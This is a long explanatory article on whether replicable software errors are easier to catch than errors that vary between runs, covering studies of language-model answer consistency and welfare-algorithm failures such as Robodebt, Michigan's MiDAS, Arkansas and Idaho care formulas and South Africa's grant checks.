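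These numbers are not estimates for welfare agencies. The tasks are office work, and Khurdi designed them so that agents would often fail on some runs and not others, because tasks that agents always or never fail can't be used to study variation. All the runs used a temperature of 0.6, and a lower setting might have produced more repetition. The study also doesn't rule out errors that recur on every run. Even if 45% of damaging pairings were perfectly repeatable, five pairings drawn at random would include none of them about 5% of the time. And the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, did fail some of Simpson and colleagues' nested-rule scenarios on every attempt. Khurdi's results support a narrower conclusion, that passing a test once is weak evidence that a language model will pass it again.

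### Where one test is enough

Financial auditors have long worried less about inconsistency in software than in people. *ISA 330*, the international standard on responding to audit risks, requires auditors to gather evidence on how consistently an organisation applied a control, such as a check that each payment matches an approved claim. A clerk might skip the check on a busy day, so the auditor looks at a number of payments. AUASB's *ASA 315 Appendix 5* (2021), an Australian auditing standard, lists the ability to "consistently apply predefined business rules" among the benefits of information technology.

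In the United States, the PCAOB's *AS 2201* governs audits of companies' controls over financial reporting. It sets out a "benchmarking" strategy for automated controls (Protiviti, 2022). Auditors test a control once and can rely on that result in later years, as long as they confirm that the program has not changed and that the organisation still has effective controls over who can change it.

This reasoning is sound for world A, but a test covers only the combination of circumstances that the auditor entered. The averaging formula gives the right answer for steady wages, so an auditor who tested it with a steady wage would get a correct answer from a faulty program. Twenty yes-or-no conditions can combine in more than a million ways.

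In world B the reasoning fails at the first step, because a single passed test proves only that p(x), the probability of an error on case x, is below 1. Unannounced updates also make it hard to confirm that a language model has not changed.

### Faults that disappear on a second try

In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) called a software fault that returns on every retry a Bohrbug and one that goes away on a retry a Heisenbug. Gray, who worked at Tandem, a maker of fault-tolerant computers, conjectured that reviews, testing and months of use remove most Bohrbugs, so most faults left in mature software are Heisenbugs.

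To test this, Gray examined error logs from the spooler, a program that queues jobs such as printing, on several dozen systems. When one process detected a fault, it stopped and a second process retried the operation. Gray counted the fault as a Bohrbug if the second process failed too, which happened with only one of the 132 faults.

Gray's logs recorded a fault only if a process detected it and stopped. A program that calculated the wrong amount and carried on would have left no entry. So although testing had apparently caught nearly all the replicable errors already, this is weaker evidence than it looks that such errors are easier to catch.

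Later counts found many more repeatable faults. Grottke, Nikora and Trivedi (2010), in *An empirical investigation of fault types in space mission system software*, classified faults in the on-board software of 18 NASA missions. *Understanding and Fixing Complex Faults in Embedded Cyberphysical Systems* (Weiss, Gautham and colleagues, 2021) reports that 61.4% of the 520 faults were Bohrbugs and 36.5% were Mandelbugs, faults that seem random because their causes are so complex. The counting method may explain part of the difference from Gray's result. A single Heisenbug that stopped the spooler fifty times could appear fifty times in Gray's logs but would count once in a study that classified the faults themselves.

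Wrong output also seems to cause serious trouble more often than crashes do. *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* (Prokop, 2024) reviewed 55 major software incidents between 1962 and 2023, most of them in aerospace. In about 85% of them, the software produced wrong output rather than none, and rebooting rarely fixed the problem.

A simple retest can miss an error even in fully deterministic arithmetic if the error depends on how long the machine has been running and the tester doesn't recreate that. In 1991, a Patriot missile-defence battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile, and 28 soldiers died. A rounding error in the battery's software grew the longer the computer ran. Rebooting would have cleared the error, so a test on a freshly started machine would probably have found nothing wrong.

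### Disagreement as a warning sign

Gray wanted to survive Heisenbugs by retrying, but an auditor can use retries to find errors. If a claimant's decision is wrong, a second run will be right, and so contradict it, with probability 1 − p(x), which is 98% in world B. If the auditor reruns all 100,000 files once in that world, about 3,920 results will differ from the original decisions, and staff who check just those files will find about 1,960 of the 2,000 errors. (An agency could do the same with live claims before sending its letters.) In world A, rerunning the files would find none of the errors.

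Errors in World B are unusually easy to catch by rerunning cases, though, because every p(x) is low. If instead 2,500 difficult cases each had an error probability of 0.8 and all the others had zero, the agency would still make about 2,000 wrong decisions a year, but a rerun would contradict only about 400 of them.

Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, measured how well disagreement between answers reveals errors on real questions. They gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 questions from four sets of financial problems, including professional exams. They then altered each question in up to ten ways, such as reordering the answer options, paraphrasing the question or adding irrelevant text, and made three variants for each type of alteration. They scored agreement among the answers to the original and its variants from 0 to 1, and treated 0.8 or more as consistent.

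| Answers across the variants | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 33.7% |

Inconsistency is a useful warning. A checker who reviewed only the inconsistent answers would read about 10% of the total and find 40% of the errors, but would miss the 60% that were among the consistent answers. In 78% of those consistent errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every variant, and most of them remained even when Zhang and colleagues required perfect consistency.

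Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated the two kinds of error more directly. They drew 15 extra answers to each question that a model had got wrong, and called the error self-consistent if all of them meant the same thing as the original. They then tested a detection method that measures how much the meaning varies between answers. Its score is the chance that it rates a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across four small models and two sets of questions, the method scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones. The low scores follow almost by definition, since the method has no variation to measure when the answers all mean the same thing. More worryingly, as models got larger, the errors that varied became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent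 errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

Those models are old, but a more recent experiment points to the same conclusion. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested each of two Qwen3 models with and without written reasoning. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on, by a median of 13 percentage points. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, and the share of problems on which they got fewer than half their attempts right fell from 36.9% to 13.6%. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question always match, so this result matters more for decisions such as benefit amounts and dates. Better models may make fewer errors, but the remaining ones may be harder to find by rerunning.

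Consistency may be a bad sign in some settings. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models that applied concepts more consistently were more vulnerable to clinician-validated mistakes, even after controlling for benchmark scores.

Asking a different model would probably expose some of the errors that the first one repeats. Tan and colleagues found that, among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors, only 9.6% led Llama3.1-70B to make the same error consistently. But Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 had 159 consistent errors in common, about three and a half times the 45 they would have expected if the two models failed independently. An auditor who assumed that the models failed independently would therefore put too much trust in their agreement.

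## Noticing a consistent error: three Australian cases

Between 2003 and 2024, Australia's benefit system had three large errors that recurred whenever the same kind of case came up. The argument for replicable errors depends on repetition getting errors noticed, which should have brought all three to light quickly. Robodebt, a debt-recovery scheme, drew loud complaints within months of going online, but the government kept it running for another three years. Income apportionment, a way of dividing wages between benefit periods, continued for about 17 years before a senator questioned it. When software unlawfully cancelled the payments of about a thousand job seekers, the tribunal that reviews such decisions never detected the fault.

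### How Robodebt calculated a debt

Centrelink, the agency that pays Australian benefits, works out most working-age payments fortnight by fortnight, so people with casual jobs have to report their earnings every two weeks. Robodebt compared those reports with the income that employers had declared to the tax office. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, describes what happened next. The software spread the tax-office figure evenly over the fortnights it covered, and took the average as the person's true income in each one. (Kyrou is a judge who headed the federal tribunal that hears benefit appeals.)

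Suppose, to simplify the real rules, that a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100. Someone earns $26,000 in a full-time job from July to December, the first half of Australia's tax year, and then leaves to study. From January to June they claim the benefit for 13 fortnights, correctly report no income and receive $6,500, the full amount they are due. Robodebt divides $26,000 by the year's 26 fortnights and gets $1,000 for each. With that income, the benefit would have been only $50 a fortnight, so the software calculates an overpayment of $450 a fortnight, or $5,850. The department then adds a 10% "recovery fee", which brings the debt to $6,435.

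Deanna Amato, whose court case eventually ended the scheme, had worked and studied in this pattern. She was not unusual. Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, and Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher writing on Austaxpolicy, found very few of them in the department's data. Among recipients who had earnings, the share whose income was stable over the year ranged from under 3% on youth payments to between 5% and 10% on parenting payments.

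Before Robodebt, a mismatch between the two sets of records only started an inquiry. A compliance officer looked at the most suspicious files and often contacted the person and their employer. Carney (2018) reports in *Robo-Debt Illegality* that just 7% of mismatches used to end in a debt. Under Robodebt, recipients had to explain the mismatch themselves, and the department assumed an overpayment if they didn't reply or their explanation seemed unsatisfactory. According to a summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, some of the income dated from 2010-11, so people could need payslips several years old.

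The department had raised about 20,000 debts a year by hand, and at its peak Robodebt raised that many in a week. Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice After the Robodebt Royal Commission*, puts the total at 794,000 false debts against 526,000 people. The government had to repay or write off $1.751 billion, or about $2,200 per debt.

### Five years of warnings

The first warning came in December 2014, before the scheme existed, when in-house lawyers advised that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation and that the department had to use people's actual fortnightly income. The government went ahead without changing the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* describes one reason the objection did not stop the proposal. In 2015, an official intentionally misled staff at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for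 benefits policy, while they were preparing the proposal for a Cabinet committee.

Recipients could see the error as soon as they got their letters. In September 2016, the month the online system went live, Rosemary Gay, a retired bookkeeper, received a debt notice for more than $64,000. She had kept every payslip and could tell that the figure was arithmetically impossible, as tdunlop recounts in *Robodebt was both a crime and a preventable disaster*. People with similar letters found each other through a social media campaign called #NotMyDebt, and by the end of 2016 the scheme was under heavy public criticism, which ministers deflected.

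In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that a second official intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the inquiry. But according to Carney, the Royal Commission found that the Ombudsman's office had its own doubts about the scheme's legality and left them out of its reports.

Terry Carney also sat part-time on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which gave people a fresh decision on their debts. One of the disputed debts came up for decision in March 2017. Carney ordered the department to answer specific questions of law and invited it to the hearing. The department did not attend, and its written submissions skipped two of the questions and did not address whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaging was unlawful because an average is not sufficient evidence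 of what someone earned in a particular fortnight. The department's lawyers found no grounds for an appeal, but the department kept using averaging and did not mention the ruling to the tribunal in later cases. Later that year the government did not reappoint Carney, according to *Australia's kakistocracy*, in the legal magazine Justinian.

Other members of the tribunal reached the same view. Kyrou reports that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal made 431 decisions that questioned averaging as evidence of income or debt, and about 114 that accepted it in the circumstances of the case. Carney counts only about 210 that ruled Robodebt itself unlawful. In April 2018 Carney argued publicly that the debts had no legal foundation. Outside lawyers had also drafted advice that the scheme was unlawful, but the department never had the draft finalised.

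The government stopped raising debts based solely on averaging in November 2019, when Amato's test case in the Federal Court led it to admit that the scheme was unlawful. This was almost five years after the first legal advice.

### Why the tribunal's rulings had so little effect

The tribunal heard benefit cases in two tiers. First-tier hearings were private, the claimant usually appeared alone, and the tribunal did not publish its decisions. Either side could then ask for a second-tier review, and the tribunal usually published those decisions. The department never asked for one after losing a Robodebt case, so each of those rulings cancelled or changed only one person's debt. In May 2018 an official recommended against a challenge because it would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". The head of the department, who had a legal duty to take account of relevant tribunal decisions,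 did not hear about the adverse ones.

The 114 decisions that accepted averaging also helped the department, which argued that it could keep using the method because not every tribunal member had rejected it. Tribunal members disagreed with each other about one time in five, even though the software applied the same formula to everyone. Some of the 114 decisions may have depended on unusual evidence, but together they weaken the idea that reviewers will respond consistently to a consistent error.

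Carney calculates that only about one false debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal, and gives several reasons. Claimants first had to go through two internal reviews, one of which the department had imposed without any basis in legislation. The department also avoided issuing the formal final decision that a claimant needed before going to the tribunal. Many people presumably paid or gave up.

At that rate, an error can harm many people without ever reaching a tribunal. If each wrong decision has an independent 1 in 2,000 chance of reaching a hearing, the chance that n wrong decisions produce at least one hearing is 1 − (1,999/2,000)ⁿ, which passes 50% only when n is about 1,400. Robodebt was so large that hundreds of cases still reached a tribunal, but a smaller error could easily produce no hearings.

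### Seventeen years of misallocated wages

Income apportionment was a much less dramatic mistake. Until December 2020, wages legally counted in the fortnight in which a person "first earned, derived or received" them. But people's pay periods often overlapped two benefit fortnights, and their payslips often didn't show which days they had worked. So Centrelink unlawfully spread the pay evenly over the days of the pay period and divided it between the two fortnights.

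For example, suppose a student earns $280 on a Saturday, in a pay week that runs from Monday to Sunday, and one benefit fortnight ends on the Wednesday of that week. Centrelink treats the wages as $40 a day, so it counts $120 in the first fortnight and $160 in the second, although all $280 belongs in the second. Centrelink therefore overstates the student's income by $120 in the first fortnight and understates it by $120 in the second, and the effects on the benefit may partly cancel out.

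Apportionment was the same kind of mistake as Robodebt, but it usually spread income across a few weeks rather than a year. It did much less harm to each person but affected many more people. *Evidentiary Burdens and the Recovery of Social Security Debts* (Rudge and O'Donovan, 2026) cites the department's estimate that it affected up to 1.7 million people, with debts totalling about $2.9 billion. Victoria Legal Aid's *High Court decision provides important clarity for up to three million people* (2026) gives a higher figure in its title. Most of the $2.9 billion was probably not an error, though. When officials recalculated a sample of the debts by counting wages when people received them, the sample's total fell by only about 7%.

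In *Lessons in lawfulness*, Commonwealth Ombudsman Iain Anderson (2023) reports that the practice began in 2003 at the latest and that awareness of the problem spread slowly even after someone had spotted it. A senator raised it with officials at a parliamentary hearing in October 2020. An unrelated change in the law ended the practice that December, and in February 2021 the tribunal sent two debts back for recalculation. The agencies sought legal advice and, from mid-2021, put most of the affected reviews on hold.

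From about March 2021, people complained to the Ombudsman that their reviews were taking too long. Staff looked into these complaints one at a time for nearly two years without learning that they had a common cause. The agencies did not explain the cause until February 2023, by which time about 13,000 reviews were on hold and another 87,000 potential debts were in doubt. The same underlying error was behind many of the complaints, but the complaints were about the delay.

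In August 2023 Anderson published a finding that apportionment had been unlawful. The agencies planned to recalculate a debt only if the person asked for a review, and Anderson criticised this as inflexible and potentially unfair. A second report, *Accountability in Action* (Anderson, 2023), dealt with the response to people already affected. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Income apportionment* reports that the agencies accepted 11 recommendations from the two reports and part of a twelfth.

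By then the government had conceded that its old method, apportionment, was wrong, but there was still no agreement about the right one. The case meant to settle this concerned Matthew Chaplin, a casual grocery worker whose payslips did not record the days he had worked. In January 2024 a tribunal member held that apportionment was lawful, and the department, which had already abandoned the practice, had to appeal.

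In August 2024 a three-member panel, led by Kyrou, rejected both sides' readings of the law. It held that people earned their wages at the end of each pay period, when they became legally entitled to the money. The department said it would keep using its own interpretation while the courts considered the question. The Full Federal Court then unanimously rejected the panel's view and held that a casual employee earns wages by doing the work. The court split two to one on what to do when nobody knows which days the employee worked.

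The High Court of Australia's *Chaplin v Secretary, Department of Social Services & Anor* (2026) answered that last question in June 2026. If officials know that someone received income but can't establish when they earned it, they must count it as of when the person received it. Legal Aid NSW's *Statement on calculating social security debts* (2026) stresses that the ruling concerned how to recalculate the debts, and still describes apportionment as unauthorised. By then, Parliament had passed an Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2025) that retrospectively validates decisions that would have been invalid merely because officials had apportioned income earned between July 1991 and December 2020.

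An auditor checking Chaplin's benefit payments in 2015 would therefore have needed to know how the law should apply to payslips with missing dates, which specialists were still arguing over in 2026. The department's 2019 debt was $911.98 under apportionment and $806.16 under the method that replaced it. The difference is large enough to matter to a student, but nobody could have spotted it without first answering that legal question.

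### Software that missed a change in the law

Australian job seekers have to complete tasks such as applying for jobs and attending appointments. Since 2018, a largely automated system called the Targeted Compliance Framework has recorded their failures as demerit points. Someone who repeatedly misses tasks without a valid reason can lose a week's payment, then two weeks', and then have the payment cancelled. After a cancellation they must wait four weeks and apply again.

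Until April 2022, the law required officials at the final stage to cancel the payment of anyone who had persistently failed to meet the requirements and had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then made cancellation discretionary, so an official had to consider the person's circumstances before deciding, but nobody built that step into the system. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that 964 people lost their payments automatically and unlawfully before the department paused these cancellations in July 2024. Another 45 people lost theirs afterwards under a related provision.

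The program did exactly what it had done before April 2022, when doing so was lawful. A tester who compared its output before and after that date would have found no difference, and a test case written under the old Act would still have passed. The cancellations didn't reveal the fault either, because some of the 964 people might have lost their payments even if an official had properly considered their circumstances, and a lawful cancellation letter could have looked much the same as theirs.

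The agencies' own quality checks missed the problem, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman criticised a significant delay between discovering it and pausing the cancellations. Carney notes that the tribunal neither detected the error nor referred it to anyone. One possible reason is that few or none of these cases reached the tribunal. At Robodebt's rate of 1 in 2,000, there was only about a 38% chance that it would hear even one. The true rate may have been higher, since people who lose their whole income have a strong reason to appeal. But a member hearing such a case would also have had to notice that the official's judgment was missing.

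Another error in the framework may have been larger. *Australian Social Services Scandals* (Carney, 2026) describes how the system miscounted the 28 days that people had to reconnect with their employment service. The system started counting when the person failed to connect, but the law required it to start when they were first notified of the failure. By one estimate, this put about 310,000 people at risk of cancellation. Deloitte, which the department hired to review the framework, could not confirm that any aspect of it complied with the law.

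### Unseen, accepted and suppressed errors

| | Robodebt | Income apportionment | Automatic cancellations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | April 2015 to November 2019 | At least 2003 to December 2020 | April 2022 to July 2024 |
| People affected | 526,000 | Up to 1.7 million (department's estimate) | 964, and 45 more after the pause |
| Effect on one person | A false debt, on average about $2,200 | Usually a small overpayment or underpayment | Loss of the whole payment |
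| What it took to see the fault | Old payslips or a good memory | A different reading of the law | A comparison of the software with the amended Act |

How often an error recurred does not explain how quickly people noticed it. Apportionment affected about three times as many people as Robodebt and lasted almost four times as long, yet it never produced anything like #NotMyDebt. The size of the individual error seems to have mattered more. People are more likely to notice a demand for thousands of dollars they know they don't owe than an ordinary-looking payment that is a few dollars out. Repetition probably helped Robodebt's victims once they had noticed, because strangers could compare similar letters and realise they had the same problem.

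Three cases can't establish a general rule. The selection also favours the premise that repeated errors get noticed, because the comparison can only include errors that eventually came to light.

The automatic cancellations come closest to an error that nobody noticed. Recipients knew they had lost their payments, but apparently nobody checked the program against the new law for a long time.

Staff applied apportionment openly every day. Its apparent purpose, which Rudge and O'Donovan trace to the department's own guide to the law, was to stop people from delaying their wages until a later fortnight. Carney calls the mistake "unintentional and undetected". That is true of its illegality, but people saw the method and assumed it was the law. Even in 2024, a tribunal member examined the method and found nothing unlawful.

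People saw the Robodebt error and objected, but they failed to stop it because officials kept their objections from spreading. It is less clear how many officials knew they were doing this. In 2021 a Federal Court judge found little evidence that the responsible ministers and senior public servants actually knew how weak the legal basis was. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found serious corrupt conduct by two of the six people it investigated and cleared the other four. Suppression didn't require everyone to know, though, because much of it resulted from a rule that kept first-tier decisions unpublished and long predated the scheme.

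Publishing Carney's 2017 ruling might have ended Robodebt two years earlier, but it would not have helped with the automatic cancellations, for which there was no known ruling to publish. To prevent those, somebody needed to update the test cases when Parliament changed the law.

### Reforms since Robodebt

A new Administrative Review Tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024, and most of the changes are aimed at suppression. Kyrou describes five of them:

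- The tribunal's president must tell ministers and agencies about systemic problems that show up in its cases.
- A senior panel can decide important questions, and most other members must take its guidance into account in similar cases.
- The Administrative Review Council, an oversight body that lost its funding in 2015-16, is back and can investigate systemic problems.
- The tribunal can compel an agency to attend a hearing.
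- The tribunal must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law or have significant implications for policy.

Kyrou thinks the tribunal would have acted on Robodebt no later than March 2017 under these rules, although a department could still avoid a panel ruling by offering to settle. Separately, a 2025 Act requires officials to assist the Ombudsman and gives the Ombudsman more access to agency records.

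Apportionment was an early test of the new system. In December 2024, after the department declined to follow the panel's ruling, Kyrou issued the tribunal's first notice of a systemic issue. The Council decided in March 2025 not to hold an inquiry. The department's resistance was justified, since the courts rejected the panel's reading. Still, the episode shows that the system can make a dispute public without forcing anyone to resolve it.

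The new tribunal has also published few of its social security decisions so far. It had finalised 4,358 such cases by the end of June 2025 and, according to Carney, had published 104 decisions by the end of July. Many of the unpublished decisions may be routine, but outsiders can't search them for patterns.

The Royal Commission also wanted a legal framework for automated decisions, publication of business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them, and a body with power to audit such systems. According to the Carney lecture, none of these was yet in place. From 10 December 2026, agencies will have to disclose in their privacy policies when a computer program uses personal information to make significant decisions, but not how the program works.

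### Would the reforms catch a language model's errors?

Carney tests the reforms on two imaginary programs. One is lawful but has all of Robodebt's other features, and relies on, say, a mathematical or factual mistake. The other replaces the formula with a sophisticated learned model or language model, with similarly attractive projected savings. Carney doubts that either would have ended under the old system without a change of government.

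To judge whether the new system would do better, Carney asks whether people could find out that software was involved, whether they could get their own decision reviewed, whether that review would lead to action for everyone else, and whether the government would then fix the problem. He calls the overall result "worrying". The system does fairly well on individual review, but the workings of the program could still stay secret, particularly if the details were in Cabinet documents, and probably very few people would reach the tribunal. Even after a referral, nothing guarantees that the agency will correct the fault.

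A learned model used to select people for investigation might escape tribunal review, because an appeal generally needs a final decision and a fraud score is only a step towards one. Carney argues that individuals should still not be able to appeal against a score, since human investigators also have to choose which cases to look at first, but wants regulators to check such models for bias. That would leave a regulator that Australia has not yet created solely responsible for noticing a systematic error.

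Carney mostly gives the same answers for a learned model and a language model, but errors that vary between runs would be harder to identify as systemic. The tribunal can report a systemic problem only if somebody recognises the same fault in several cases. Robodebt made this fairly easy, because the same objection to averaging applied to every debt. Suppose a language model instead overlooked an end date in one file, counted a payment twice in another and misread a medical certificate in a third. Three tribunal members could correct all three decisions without suspecting a common cause, or could attribute the mistakes to careless staff.

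Robodebt's consistency also helped investigators afterwards. The department had not labelled its Robodebt cases, so staff spent a long time going through the tribunal files by hand to find them for the Royal Commission. They looked for recorded earnings that were identical from one fortnight to the next, a pattern that the formula left in each file and that real casual earnings almost never show.

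## Proving a consistent error in court

In the four cases below, the people who needed to prove an error had no access to the system, so they could not rerun a decision and use the same wrong answer as proof. The argument that replicable errors are easier to catch depends on that access. The faults came to light in other ways: a state rechecked its own files, lawyers cross-examined officials, a judge ordered a department to hand over its formula, and rejected applicants swore affidavits.

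### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency started using MiDAS, a $47 million computer system, to find fraud. The agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators. According to *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026), MiDAS spread a person's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks of the quarter, much as Robodebt later did with annual income. If someone worked for the first five weeks and truthfully reported no earnings for the other eight, all eight reports looked false.

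The system then posted a questionnaire to the person's online account and allowed ten days for a reply. Many of these accounts were dormant because MiDAS was searching up to six years back. The agency didn't email, write or call to tell people to look. If someone didn't reply, or answered yes to one of the questions, MiDAS recorded fraud. The agency could then demand up to four times the original benefit, plus interest.

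Legal-aid offices soon suspected a fault because so many accused claimants called them. The administrative law judges who heard appeals saw it too. One wrote that the agency's evidence "would be laughable, were it not such a serious matter". Gilman thinks these cases should have alerted the agency by 2014. Instead, according to a newspaper investigation that Gilman cites, managers complained to a senior official in the hearings system, who pressured the most critical judges. The agency kept making automated findings until August 2015, when it stopped under pressure from the federal government, a class action and the press.

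Far more people appealed in Michigan than under Robodebt. By the agency's later count, appeals settled 4,955 of about 67,700 fraud cases, or one in 14, while only about one Robodebt debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that the fraud finding was upheld in only 8% of appeals. But each appeal settled only one case, and the people who appealed may have had stronger cases than those who didn't.

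Only the state could reopen the other files to find out how often MiDAS was wrong. It published the first results in December 2016. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that 20,965 of 22,427 findings, or 93%, were not fraud. By August 2017 the agency had reviewed every case that had not gone to appeal, as it reported in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

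| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

A person could still owe money after a reversal. The agency said that in most of these cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not meant to cheat.

The investigators' 44% error rate is still very high, and an interim report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), suggests a reason. Among reversed cases with some staff involvement, 72% of the original findings relied on averaged wages. The staff had evidently accepted the software's method, so their review could not catch its main mistake.

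The US Department of Labor had disallowed averaging as evidence, so the agency reversed any finding that depended on it unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Employers often didn't, so the agency mostly didn't have to work out what people had actually earned. Showing that the method was unsound was much easier than reconstructing one person's wages for a particular week several years earlier.

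### Arkansas's home-care hours

In January 2016, Arkansas stopped letting nurses decide how many hours of home care elderly and disabled people needed. Instead, an algorithm used the answers to a long questionnaire to sort each person into a category with a set number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had been getting the maximum of 56 hours a week, and the algorithm cut this to 32. *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2020) reports that nearly half of recipients were worse off. One amputee lost hours because the system recorded "no foot problems".

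Recipients could compare their new hours with the old ones, so they suspected a fault immediately. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued in May 2016, and by October its lawyers were cross-examining officials in federal court. The officials admitted they didn't know how the system worked. They had also missed errors that the plaintiffs' side had found, and often lacked the expertise to find them.

Two coding mistakes emerged during the litigation. The software company had installed a version of the algorithm that ignored problems related to diabetes. It had also coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, usually too few. Both errors were replicable, yet the department had apparently never checked the program's output against the published algorithm, and recipients had no way to check it themselves.

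Both main rulings were based on procedural failures rather than on these mistakes. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016) reports that the federal judge found the department had not given recipients adequate notice of how it now calculated their hours. In May 2018 a state judge barred the algorithm because the department had not properly consulted the public before adopting it. The Associated Press (2018) reports that within a week the department proposed an emergency rule to bring the algorithm back, and that the judge suspended the rule and held the department in contempt.

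If a court rules only that an agency gave inadequate notice, the agency can lawfully keep using a faulty formula once it announces it correctly. Such a ruling also doesn't help people in other states. Calo and Citron wrote in 2020 that New York was still using the algorithm challenged in Arkansas. *Medicaid Home-Based Care* reports that Arkansas moved to a simpler system in 2019, which found 30% of the people on the programme ineligible for any care.

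### Idaho's disability budgets

Idaho used a formula to set yearly care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. In 2011 many of these budgets fell sharply. According to the American Civil Liberties Union of Idaho, which represented the participants, the state refused to explain the cuts because it considered the formula a trade secret. The participants sued in January 2012, in *K.W. v. Armstrong*, and the judge ordered the state to disclose the formula.

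Experts for the participants could then examine how the state had built the formula. Before fitting it to past spending, the department had discarded about two-thirds of its records as incomplete or implausible. In March 2016 the court held that the resulting budgets were arbitrary and violated the constitutional right to due process, which requires a fair procedure before the government takes something away.

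Unlike the lawyers in Arkansas, the experts didn't need to find a programming mistake, because the budgets could have been arbitrary even if the program had applied the formula perfectly.

### South Africa's test of bank deposits

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for adults with little or no income. It now pays R370 (about $23) a month to about 8 million people. The social security agency automatically searches government databases for signs that applicants have other income, and asks banks how much money they received that month. The agency refuses the grant if the deposits exceed R624.

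The bank check counts every deposit as income. If an unemployed woman with no income receives R700 from her sister to buy school uniforms for the sister's children, the check counts the R700 as her income and rejects her. The databases can also be out of date, listing people as employed or studying long after they have stopped.

The High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025) cites a university research unit that reported as early as October 2021 that the unemployment data were one to two years old. The unit estimated that the system was wrongly rejecting 35% of eligible people, or about 4.5 million out of 13 million. New rules in April 2022 coincided with a fall in approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million, although they also lowered the income limit and required online applications.

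Two organisations, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, went to court in July 2023. They didn't have the software, but they had affidavits from 79 grant applicants. The government did not contradict the evidence about database errors and accepted that the databases were unreliable. The agency had also called the bank check a blunt instrument in its own reports. In January 2025 the court found both checks unlawful. It held that "income" meant money received regularly from work or investments, which excludes the sister's R700.

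Whether the bank check makes an error therefore depends on what "income" means, as with income apportionment in Australia. The government argued that any money received should count, and that leaving out loans and gifts would cost up to R60 billion a year. The judge concluded that officials were using the check to limit the number of recipients.

Appealing to the agency had been almost useless. Applicants could not submit new evidence, and the appeal repeated the same checks. Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports that, according to the applicants, 99% of appeals failed. Repeating a deterministic check on the same data does not test whether the check is accurate, so the failure rate was not evidence that the original decisions were sound, though officials might have read it that way.

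The government appealed the ruling, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. The Treasury warned the judges that expanding the grant as the High Court had ordered could cost R139 billion a year (Damons, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*, 2026). The court had still not given judgment on 25 November (Damons, *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant*, 2026).

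### How long proof took

| Case | Who suspected a fault early | What exposed it | Time from launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | Claimants, legal-aid offices and appeal judges | The state's review of its own files | 3 years 2 months |
| Arkansas | Recipients whose hours fell | Cross-examination and analysis by the plaintiffs' side | About 10 months |
| Idaho | Participants whose budgets fell | Experts' analysis of the formula, after a court order | Nearly 5 years |
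| South Africa | Rejected applicants and researchers | Affidavits and official admissions | 4 years 8 months, with an appeal pending |

In all four cases, people suspected a fault long before anyone proved it. Proof came much faster in Arkansas than in the other three, probably because recipients could compare their hours with the previous year's and their lawyers soon got officials to testify in court. The errors in Michigan were just as consistent, but the evidence of their scale was in files that only the agency could open.

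### Why one faulty rule suits a class action

Evidence of a replicable error can support a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. US federal courts allow this only if the members share a question whose answer will settle a central issue in all their claims "in one stroke", as the Supreme Court put it in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011). For the averaging formula, the shared question is whether an agency can treat a quarterly average as proof of what someone earned in a particular week. If it cannot, every fraud finding that depends on an average fails, and the court does not need to hear from each claimant.

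Wal-Mart's employees failed this test. They alleged that the company discriminated against women in pay and promotion, but local managers made those decisions at their own discretion, and the court saw no common reason behind them. People harmed by a language model's varied mistakes might face a similar problem.

The shared question can also be about the agency's procedure rather than the error, however. *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (2020) notes that many lawsuits over benefits algorithms argue that the agency denied people due process. If an agency sends everyone the same uninformative letter, a court can rule on the letter without deciding whose benefits were wrong. That argument would work equally well against a system whose errors vary from run to run.

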